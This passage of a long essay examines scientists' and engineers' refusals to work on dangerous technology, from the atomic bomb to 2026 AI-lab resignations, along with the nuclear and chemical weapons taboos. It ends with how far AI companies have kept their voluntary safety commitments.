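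The record probably misses some cases in which scientists held back. Berg's decision in 1971 is famous because of what followed, but a scientist who quietly drops a dangerous idea usually leaves no trace, and publishing a warning may give the idea to somebody else. Because nobody can count these private decisions, the public moratoria may lead us to underestimate scientists' consciences, but they are still fair evidence of how hard it is to get other people to hold back too.

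## Does it change anything if conscientious people refuse to take part?

A scientist who can't persuade a whole field to stop can still refuse to do the work herself. The effect of her refusal depends largely on who does the work instead.

### George and the weapons laboratory

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who can't find a job. George is in poor health and has small children, and his wife has to work to support them, which strains the family. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably speed up the research.

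A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, will usually tell George to take the job. His family would be better off and the weapons would probably arrive later. George would feel bad about the work, and a consequentialist can count that against taking the job, but it is unlikely to outweigh these benefits.

Williams doubted that this was the right answer, and he objected even more to how obvious it looks to a utilitarian. The calculation makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. Williams thought that people build their lives around certain commitments. He called it an attack on George's integrity to require him to drop his whenever somebody else's plans change the calculation, because George would no longer be acting on his own convictions.

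Integrity may give George a good reason to refuse, but that doesn't mean his refusal will lead to fewer weapons. A consequentialist can also object that the people the weapons might kill have more at stake than George does.

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover defended a mostly consequentialist view and rejected the common excuse that one's own part in something harmful is too small to matter. He imagined 100 hungry bandits who find 100 villagers, each with a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit eats one villager's lunch, each has plainly harmed someone. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager notices what any single bandit took, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total. By the same reasoning, an engineer who writes a thousandth of the code for a dangerous system can't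 excuse herself by pointing out how little she wrote.

People also say that somebody else would do it anyway, which is harder to answer. If another bandit would replace anyone who stays at home, the villagers lose all their beans regardless. Glover accepted that this excuse is sometimes sound, but he thought people used it too readily because they overlooked side effects, such as the influence of one person's example on others.

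### Adding up a refusal

We can set out the effect of refusing as a simple account:

effect of refusing = refuser's contribution − replacement's contribution − influence lost inside + signal sent to others

The two contributions are the danger each person's work would add. Influence lost is the danger the refuser could have prevented by arguing for caution from inside, and the signal is the danger other people prevent because they heard about the refusal. A positive total means refusing makes the world safer. All the numbers below are invented.

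| | Refuser's contribution | Replacement's contribution | Influence lost | Signal | Effect of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily replaced engineer | 10 | 9 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Scarce specialist | 100 | 40 | 20 | 5 | +45 |
| Safety researcher | −10 | −8 | 2 | 0.5 | −3.5 |

The engineer's refusal does slight harm because her replacement is nearly as good and she loses the chance to object in meetings. That result would reverse if the signal sent by her refusal were worth more than 1, so her decision depends on the number that is hardest to estimate. The specialist's refusal does a lot of good, even though she gives up ten times as much influence as the engineer. The safety researcher's contribution to the danger is negative because her work reduces it, and a slightly worse replacement would reduce it less.

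Employers also don't always fully replace people who refuse. A company may have to raise its pay to attract someone else, and it may then hire fewer people. If the supply of workers and the company's demand for them respond equally to pay, one refusal leaves the company about half a worker short on average. A company that will pay almost anything for staff fills nearly the whole gap. If the replacement comes from a rival laboratory, that laboratory loses a worker.

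The effect of one person's refusal can depend on how many others refuse. Suppose a project needs 20 specialists and only 25 people in the world are qualified. The first five refusals don't stop the project, but the sixth does, and it couldn't have done so without the other five. Someone who thinks that anywhere from zero to nine others will refuse, with each number equally likely, has a one in ten chance that her own refusal will stop the project. That may be reason enough to refuse if the project is dangerous.

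### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the Allied programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. He told the story in his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985). In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project. He asked to leave Los Alamos, the project's laboratory in New Mexico, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

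Nothing suggests that Rotblat's departure delayed the first atomic bomb test on 16 July 1945. He was one physicist in a laboratory of thousands. His departure also did almost nothing to signal his objection, because the authorities let him go on condition that he didn't tell colleagues his reasons. They heard that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland.

Rotblat lost his chance to influence the project from inside when he left, but people who stayed had little success in influencing it. In July 1945 Leo Szilard, who had remained with the project in Chicago, collected about 70 signatures on a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan before offering the country public terms of surrender, but Truman probably never saw the petition.

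Rotblat's example became influential only later. He helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament from 1957, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation. But Szilard, who had worked on the bomb until the end of the war, also attended the first conference, so a scientist did not have to leave the project early to campaign against the bomb afterwards.

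Rotblat said that many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason he had, but carried on after that reason disappeared. He thought the most common motive for staying was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. People can start work because of a race and then find other reasons to continue.

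### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

Four years later, some of America's leading scientists opposed a weapon from a much stronger position. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and the United States government was considering an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met at the end of October, and all eight members present opposed the effort.

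In 1949, six members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee wrote that the United States should never build the hydrogen bomb. Two others, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wrote separately that it was "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the United States to invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, and noted that it could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had. So even the two members who condemned the weapon most strongly wanted some assurance that other countries wouldn't build it.

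Truman overruled the committee on 31 January 1950. The United States exploded its first full hydrogen device on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion on 12 August 1953, and a full two-stage hydrogen bomb on 22 November 1955.

Soviet scientists had begun working on the hydrogen bomb before Truman decided to pursue it. Andrei Sakharov, one of the Soviet bomb's main designers, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov knew the Soviet programme well, but he was guessing about Stalin, and nobody can test his guess because the United States never offered to hold back.

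Several of the weapon's opponents later helped build it. Fermi did calculations for it at Los Alamos. The physicist Hans Bethe at first declined to join, but later did. He gave almost the same reasons George's colleague would have given, that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't and that he hoped to be a force for disarmament from inside.

Even a specialist with rare skills may be hard to replace for only a few years. In early 1951, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam devised the design that made the American hydrogen bomb practical. If both had refused to work on it, the American test might have come much later. But Soviet physicists arrived at a similar design by 1954, so refusals in one country would probably have delayed the weapon rather than prevented it.

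### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to analyse drone footage with machine learning, and Google became a contractor. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter in the spring of 2018 saying that the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

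The protest clearly changed what Google did. Machine learning engineers were scarce, and rivals were eager to hire them. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, and Google's annual revenue was above $100 billion. Managers had hoped the contract would lead to much larger military ones, so Google did give something up, but far less than if it had abandoned its main business.

Project Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data analysis company that had long worked for American intelligence agencies, took over a central part of it, and Amazon and Microsoft also supplied technology. In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Microsoft employees also wrote letters against military contracts in 2018 and 2019, but the company kept the contracts. The Google protest may have delayed Maven,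 but the Pentagon found companies whose staff objected less or whose managers were more willing to ignore objections.

The case also suggests a practical use for the integrity that Williams defended. If every employee took George's colleague's advice, each would conclude that leaving was pointless, and a company could start any project without fear of losing staff. Google had to take its engineers seriously because some of them would leave without calculating whether it would make a difference. A reputation for refusing can therefore influence an employer before anybody resigns.

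### Leaving an AI company in 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

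Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so his departure probably did little to slow the company. Its effect as a public signal was much larger. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development.

He also gave people some reason to believe him. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI too, and a pause would probably lower their value. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. His complaint was partly a forecast of what racing would lead to.

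It is harder to say how much of the reaction was due to his leaving. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that others had resigned with similar warnings, but that this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Their support made the argument his resignation had started more credible. The heads of AI companies then called for a slowdown, which drew still more attention (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*).

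A refusal can also attract attention without leading a company to hold back. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and notes that Amodei then published a plan to keep building.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI had a different downside, because he had worked on safety. He had spent three and a half years there and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that OpenAI's method of trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as its systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted AI companies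 to be as careful as nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safeguards.

Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson as saying that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". If he is right, replacing them with more sincere people wouldn't solve the problem. His departure may make OpenAI's next safety report less candid, unless his successor is equally willing to press for disclosure.

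### Bengio's appeal and the case for staying

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal headed "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". He granted that employees have reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the claims that America must beat China and that each company must beat the others because only it will behave well.

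Bengio also admitted that he had once played down the danger because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. His motive resembles the curiosity that Rotblat described, though his admission doesn't prove that people who stay are deceiving themselves.

The appeal also considers the value of what people do after they leave, which the account above omits. Bengio invited them to join LawZero, his non-profit in Montreal, which is trying to build AI that doesn't scheme against people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) describes a similar choice by Joe Benton, who moved to METR, an outside evaluator of AI companies' systems. In the invented example, the safety researcher gave up 3.5 units of good by leaving, so she should leave if her new work would do more good than that.

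People who stay have a serious argument that a cautious company's exit would help its less cautious rivals. Some AI developers don't believe in the risks and don't want to slow down, and they would have a better chance of winning and could hire some of the company's staff. If the company continues, it can develop cheap safety measures that rivals might copy, and its researchers can study the most capable models before anyone else. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025, Joe Carlsmith explained why he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI, Claude. He supports restraint in developing AI and thinks the danger is substantial, but he judged, with some uncertainty, that he might do the most good there.

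Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), shows what someone can do from inside the company. Stanciuc quotes him as saying that Coxon was right, that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. The same statements about Anthropic would have been easier to dismiss if they had come from an outsider.

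This reply works better for some employees than for others. An alignment researcher with rare skills may remove danger that nobody else would. Someone who makes models more capable has to argue instead that they are replaceable or that they help a careful company stay ahead. Employees should also apply the replacement argument consistently. If a company can easily find someone else to make its models more capable, it may also be able to find someone else to test them, unless safety researchers are scarcer.

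Bengio addresses his appeal to every frontier company, but the employees most likely to act on it probably work at companies where safety-minded people have gathered. If they all left, the least cautious companies would lose hardly anyone, which is the problem Hardin described. A large joint departure could still slow a company down if it couldn't find enough replacements, and governments would learn more from it than from a single resignation. But each employee would want to know that the others were leaving too, and neither Bengio nor anyone else has found a way to assure them of that.

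Someone who stays on a project because she thinks a rival would be worse can at least decide in advance what would change her mind, such as her managers overruling a safety objection or a rival agreeing to stop. Most of Rotblat's colleagues had joined to beat Germany to the bomb, and they were still working on it when Germany surrendered.

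## Has moral revulsion kept nuclear and chemical weapons from use?

The scientists who opposed the atomic and hydrogen bombs failed to stop either weapon. Yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Some scholars give moral revulsion much of the credit. If they are right, this is probably the most successful case of moral restraint on any technology.

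The law can't easily explain why nuclear weapons haven't been used in war since 1945. In 1996 the World Court advised that using them would generally be unlawful, but it couldn't decide whether this applied to a state fighting for its survival. A treaty banning all nuclear weapons came into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

### Tannenwald's evidence for a taboo

Most people explain the non-use of nuclear weapons by deterrence, since a country that used them would risk a nuclear attack on itself. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, pointed out that countries had also held back when they had little to fear. For roughly the first ten years of the nuclear age, the United States had a monopoly or an overwhelming lead. It later lost a war in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union lost one in Afghanistan, without either country using nuclear weapons.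 Argentina, which had no nuclear weapons, seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, so its generals apparently didn't expect a nuclear response.

Tannenwald studied four wars in which the United States could have used nuclear weapons without fear of nuclear retaliation. She read records of officials' discussions and their memoirs, and interviewed some of them. If only practical considerations mattered, she expected officials to talk about targets, stockpiles and the risk of a wider war. If a taboo mattered, she expected "taboo talk", in which officials might cite other people's disapproval as a reason not to use the bomb, or might say that using it was simply wrong. Only the second is a moral commitment, since the first is a response to informal sanctions.

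She found almost no such talk from 1945. Officials had long assumed that they would use the bomb once it was ready, and the few who had doubts had to justify them. After the war, 80% of Americans surveyed approved of the bombings.

Five years later, in Korea, Chinese troops threatened to defeat the American-led forces. President Truman's military chiefs had practical objections to using the bomb. They had few bombs and might need them in Europe, they saw few good targets, and they feared that a disappointing result would make the weapon less frightening elsewhere. But Truman also abhorred the bomb. When he let slip in November 1950 that it was under consideration, the British prime minister rushed to Washington in alarm. Even the practical objections may have been partly moral, since officers who favoured the bomb tended to find suitable targets in Korea while those who opposed it tended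 not to.

President Eisenhower wanted to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon. His National Security Council discussed using it seven times in the spring of 1953, and he told the council that the "tabu" would have to be destroyed. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained about spending "such vast sums on the production of weapons we cannot use". In May the council approved a plan for atomic attacks on China if peace talks failed, but China agreed to terms a few weeks later. Because the administration considered using the bomb so often, the norm against it was not yet a taboo in the strict sense. Tannenwald says the taboo was only emerging then, and credits it with buying time.

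By the Vietnam War, many officials were unwilling even to discuss using nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, privately advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use them first. In 1965 the weapons physicist Samuel Cohen showed State Department planners designs in which a small nuclear explosion would propel metal projectiles, so that the target would suffer only conventional damage. The planners rejected all of them, including one in which the explosion would take place in the United States. Their response is some of Tannenwald's best evidence, because they objected to the kind of weapon rather than to the harm it would do.

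Tannenwald thinks President Nixon probably didn't consider using nuclear weapons wrong and held back because other people did. In 1969 his advisers drew up a plan for massive attacks on North Vietnam, possibly including nuclear strikes on supply routes, but he cancelled it after huge protests against the war.

In the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush decided in advance not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. General Colin Powell, the country's top military officer, told the defense secretary, "Let's not even think about nukes." But the United States and its allies bombed Iraq's electricity and water systems with conventional weapons, and many civilians later died of disease and lack of food, water and medical care. Tannenwald suspects that the nuclear taboo makes such destruction easier to accept, because it draws attention to the type of weapon and away from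 the harm other weapons do.

### Fear, usefulness and habit

Deterrence is still the simplest explanation of why the United States and the Soviet Union didn't attack each other with nuclear weapons once both could retaliate. Tannenwald chose cases without the danger of nuclear retaliation, but the officials she studied had other fears. During the Vietnam War, they worried that a nuclear strike would bring China into the fighting.

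Nuclear weapons may also be less useful in battle than they seem. Powell wrote in his memoirs that he had his staff study nuclear options against Iraq and learned that seriously damaging one armoured division in the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. Tannenwald replies that the United States had good conventional alternatives in 1991 partly because its leaders had come to see nuclear weapons as unacceptable. This is plausible but hard to test, since those leaders also wanted alternatives because a nuclear war with the Soviet Union would have been suicidal.

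She also counts both Eisenhower's complaints about the taboo and the near-absence of nuclear discussion in 1991 as evidence for it. She thinks people had come to take the taboo for granted by 1991, but officials who thought nuclear weapons were useless would have been equally quiet.

In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the political scientist T. V. Paul argues that nuclear states have built up a habit of restraint, largely because they worry about their reputations and about the precedent that nuclear use would set. He calls this a tradition because he thinks "taboo" is too strong a word when these states still plan for nuclear use, sometimes even against countries without nuclear weapons. On Paul's account, a leader who expected a large enough gain would break the tradition. He allows that moral disapproval matters, since a state's reputation would suffer less if nobody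 thought nuclear use was wrong.

*Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) finds that American governments resisted the norm against using nuclear weapons for years because they wanted to rely on these weapons for their security. This suggests that the norm did not serve only the powerful. Anti-nuclear campaigners, the United Nations and countries without the bomb did much to establish it. In 1956 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff predicted that the whole world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them. The campaigners are probably part of the reason he was wrong.

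### What people tell survey researchers

Since 2013, researchers have tested the nuclear taboo by asking ordinary people about imaginary wars. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans how to destroy a laboratory in Syria where al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb. Only about one in five preferred a nuclear strike when it was as likely to work as a conventional one, but about half did when it was twice as likely to work. Opponents of the nuclear strike seemed mainly to fear that it would encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

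Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, recreated Truman's choice. Americans read about a ground war with Iran that would kill another 20,000 American soldiers if it continued. The alternative was to bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, 67% preferred the bombing when conventional weapons would kill 100,000 civilians, and 55.6% preferred it when a nuclear weapon would kill the same number. The gap of about 11 percentage points is a fair measure of revulsion against nuclear weapons in particular, since the number of deaths was the same.

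Slightly more people preferred the ground war than preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million civilians, according to War on the Rocks. But Scott Sagan said in a talk reported by The Harvard Crimson (2017) that almost 60% would still approve if the president ordered the strike.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes a larger version of the Iran experiment, run in 2024 with 2,957 Americans. The researchers varied the number of soldiers at risk. Support for a nuclear strike killing 100,000 civilians was 13.8% when they mentioned no American deaths and 50% when they predicted 40,000. The 50% is lower than the 55.6% in 2017, when half as many soldiers were at risk, but the two studies recruited people differently, so opinion may not have changed. About 70% of all choices were to continue the ground war.

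The available options also affected support for a nuclear strike. Among people first offered only a strike that would kill 2 million, 27.6% chose it over the ground war. When the researchers added a strike that would kill 100,000, 40% chose one of the two strikes. One person called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". People with a firm moral commitment against nuclear use wouldn't have changed their minds, because the ground war was still available on the same terms.

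In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and found considerable support in all four countries for using nuclear weapons when doing so offered a military advantage.

CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* describes a 2025 study in which Americans heard arguments on both sides. Warnings about setting a precedent reduced support for nuclear use, even after people heard a counterargument, while moral and legal arguments had much smaller effects. This fits Paul's account better than Tannenwald's. But moral arguments may have changed few minds because people had heard them before, and those who found them convincing already opposed nuclear use.

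### From the public to the president

Stanford FSI's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* reports that Sagan and Valentino concluded public opinion was "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president considering nuclear use in a war. If they are right, this weakens the part of Tannenwald's argument about fear of public outcry more than the part about leaders' own moral beliefs. Eisenhower and Nixon held back partly because they expected an outcry, and a future president who read these surveys might expect less of one. McNamara's belief that nuclear use was wrong didn't depend on public opinion.

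The surveys can't show how large the outcry would be. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object in *The Trump Taboo Test* that such studies rely on fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. Someone who picks the nuclear option in an online survey hasn't seen pictures of the victims or heard allies condemn the attack. Surveys of Americans also can't measure opinion abroad, which greatly worried Truman's officials.

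Leaders may also be more cautious than the public. Reid Pauly examined records of American war games from 1958 to 1972 and found that the officials and officers who played were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. They had thought about escalation for much longer than survey respondents had, but they also knew they were playing a game.

A president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement, so the president's own views matter more than average opinion, and a norm that restrained one president may not restrain the next. In the 2024 experiment, people with the most punitive attitudes on matters such as the death penalty were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those with the least punitive attitudes.

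### Poison gas from 1899 to Syria

People tried to ban poison gas before any army had an effective gas weapon. At the 1899 Hague peace conference, most major powers agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread harmful gases. The American delegate, Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, refused. He saw no moral difference between choking soldiers with gas and torpedoing a ship at night, drowning hundreds of sailors.

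The declaration held for less than a year once a major war began. On 22 April 1915, German troops released chlorine from thousands of cylinders near Ypres in Belgium. Because they hadn't used projectiles, Germany could claim it had kept to the declaration's wording. Britain replied with chlorine that September, and the other main armies also began using gas. Gas injured around a million people and killed perhaps 90,000, about 1% of the soldiers who died in the war.

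The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but states could still make and store them. Many reserved the right to reply in kind, so for them it banned only first use. Italy had joined the protocol but used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China.

In the Second World War, the armies in Europe almost never used gas on the battlefield, although both sides had large stocks and Germany had secretly developed nerve agents. Moral revulsion can't be the main reason on the German side, since the same government murdered huge numbers of people in gas chambers. It didn't deter Winston Churchill either. In July 1944 he asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on Germany and told them it was "absurd to consider morality on this topic". They advised against it, partly because Germany could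 retaliate. German leaders also feared retaliation, and wrongly suspected that the Allies had nerve agents.

The norm remained fragile. Tannenwald reports that the American plan of May 1953 to attack China would have started with mustard gas, to drive soldiers out of their positions so that atomic weapons could hit them.

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents in its war with Iran in the 1980s. Responsible Statecraft (2020) puts the number of Iranian victims at about 50,000. In March 1988 Iraq also gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands of civilians. The United Nations Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons but didn't punish Iraq, and the United States kept giving Iraq intelligence.

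In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, possibly more than a thousand. The United States blamed the Syrian government and threatened to bomb it. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans the weapons altogether, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors later found that its forces had gone on using chlorine and had used sarin again in 2017. Other governments still cared about the norm against chemical weapons, but their disapproval didn't restrain a ruler who was fighting for his survival and already had few allies.

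### Why gas in particular?

People have condemned many new weapons as cruel and then got used to them. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price asked why this didn't happen with gas. He argued that the cruelty of gas isn't enough to explain it, because high explosives and flamethrowers also kill horribly and armies went on using them.

Price traced the taboo partly to an old contempt for poison as a treacherous weapon that lets the weak kill the strong. He also thought the 1899 declaration mattered, even though Germany evaded it. Delegates had accepted it easily because it seemed to require little of them, but it led people to see gas as a forbidden weapon from the beginning. Later, governments treated giving up gas as a mark of civilisation. This also made it easier to excuse using gas against people whom Europeans considered uncivilised, such as the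 Ethiopians. The medieval Church had similarly forbidden archery only against Christians.

Sceptics reply that armies gave up a weapon they didn't much want. Wind can blow gas back over the soldiers who release it, masks protect trained troops, and contaminated ground slows an advance. The record fits this objection fairly well. Italy, Japan, Iraq and Syria mostly used gas on people who had little protection and couldn't easily retaliate with gas, which is when gas works best and is least risky to use.

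The Pacific war supports Price's argument better. American planners considered using gas in 1945 against Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels on Iwo Jima. Gas would probably have worked well there, Japan could have done little to retaliate, and the United States hadn't ratified the Geneva Protocol. But President Roosevelt had promised in 1943 not to use gas first, and the Americans took the island without it, losing almost 7,000 men. Germany was still fighting, however, and fear that it would respond with gas in Europe may have contributed to the decision.

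A norm can also make a weapon less useful. Officers who dislike gas, or don't expect permission to use it, have little reason to train with it, and an untrained army will find it impractical. Tannenwald suggests that something similar happened in Korea, where American troops had almost no training in using nuclear weapons on the battlefield. Practical and moral explanations are therefore hard to separate, and together they probably account for much of the restraint on both weapons.

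### Large arsenals and a clean record

The norm against using nuclear weapons has never stopped the countries that have them from building more. The American stockpile grew from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953, while Dulles was complaining that he couldn't use them. By the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons, and it still has roughly 12,000. Tannenwald contrasts the nuclear taboo with the Hindu taboo on eating beef, because the nuclear taboo allows some countries to own the forbidden object and openly prepare to use it. To deter attacks, those countries had to persuade their enemies that they might break the taboo.

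Formal limits on nuclear arsenals are disappearing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, as GIS Reports' *Nuclear deterrence after arms control collapse* notes. China had about 300 warheads in 2019 and is on course to have nearly five times as many by 2035, according to Vandenbroeck. Russia has repeatedly threatened to use nuclear weapons over Ukraine.

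Specialists disagree about how strong the taboo is now. In *Strengthen the Nuclear Taboo*, written for the Pugwash organisation, Hoekema (2026) sees a growing feeling that nuclear weapons are "normal" weapons. The National Defense University's *Strategic Assessment 2025* puts the risk of nuclear war between great powers at its highest since the Cold War. Hautecouverture (2026), in *Is there a nuclear world order?*, cautions that people have always dramatised such periods as a "return" of nuclear weapons. Charli Carpenter took the most hopeful view in *Why the Nuclear Taboo Is Stronger Than Ever* (August 2025, reposted by QOSHE).

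Recent wars give both sides some evidence. Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, despite heavy losses and Ukrainian attacks on Russian territory. India and Pakistan struck deep inside each other's territory in May 2025, and neither used one. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* argues that countries and armed groups now attack nuclear powers because they don't expect a nuclear reply. This suggests they trust the norm, or at least the caution of the leaders they attack. But Tannenwald's method treats what leaders say as evidence of a taboo, and by that standard Russia's open threats are evidence that the taboo has weakened.

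The long record of non-use is less reassuring than it looks. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1% every year since 1945, there would still have been about a 44% chance of no use in the 81 years to 2026. Tannenwald herself thinks luck played some part.

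## Have AI companies kept their promises when keeping them was costly?

The norm against using nuclear weapons has lasted for eight decades. AI companies' main promises about dangerous uses of their technology date from 2018 or later, and the companies have already withdrawn some of the most important ones.

A company may keep a promise because it is sincere or because keeping it requires little sacrifice. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is as likely to be sincere as not. If sincere companies keep an easy promise 95% of the time and insincere ones keep it 90% of the time, seeing the company keep it should raise the outsider's estimate that it is sincere from 50% to only 51%. If the promise requires a real sacrifice and the figures are 80% and 20%, the estimate should rise to 80%. Promises that require sacrifice are therefore a much better test of sincerity, but companies have had to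 act on few of them so far.

### Promises to governments and to the Vatican

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores them on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the eight commitments. A company got a point for each question on which it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13.3%.

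Companies did well where a promise suited their business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which they would want to do anyway to sell them. They did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The average on that commitment was about 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but that isn't possible if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks.)

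Good security is expensive, so companies may be neglecting a costly promise here. But they also have good reason to keep their security measures private, and the researchers counted only what companies disclosed. Some of the signers hardly develop models and have few weights to protect.

We also can't tell from the scores whether the commitments changed anything. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 44.6%. The researchers suspect the first group scored higher because its business practices fitted the commitments better.

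At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that could become much more costly to keep. They said they would set thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish frameworks explaining how by February 2025. Four more companies joined later. In early 2026 Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted 12 companies with such frameworks, so at least eight of the 20 signers seem not to have published one.

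The frameworks that do exist are fairly weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries, and no company got more than 35%.

Nobody has the authority to decide whether a company kept the Seoul commitments. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking them by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and publishing details of its safety tests only weeks later. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, and the dispute went no further.

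In February 2020 the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, and signed it along with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian government minister. Signers endorse six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Cisco signed in 2024. Jewish and Muslim leaders and representatives of several Asian religions have also signed.

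The Rome Call has no audits, complaints procedure or penalties. Pope Francis set up a foundation in 2021 to promote it, but not to enforce it. The Church can't expel a company such as IBM, as the Lateran Council threatened to do to archers. The principles are also so broad that it is hard to think of a product they would clearly forbid. A company can endorse their appeal to human dignity without any religious belief, so its signature isn't evidence of a religious commitment.

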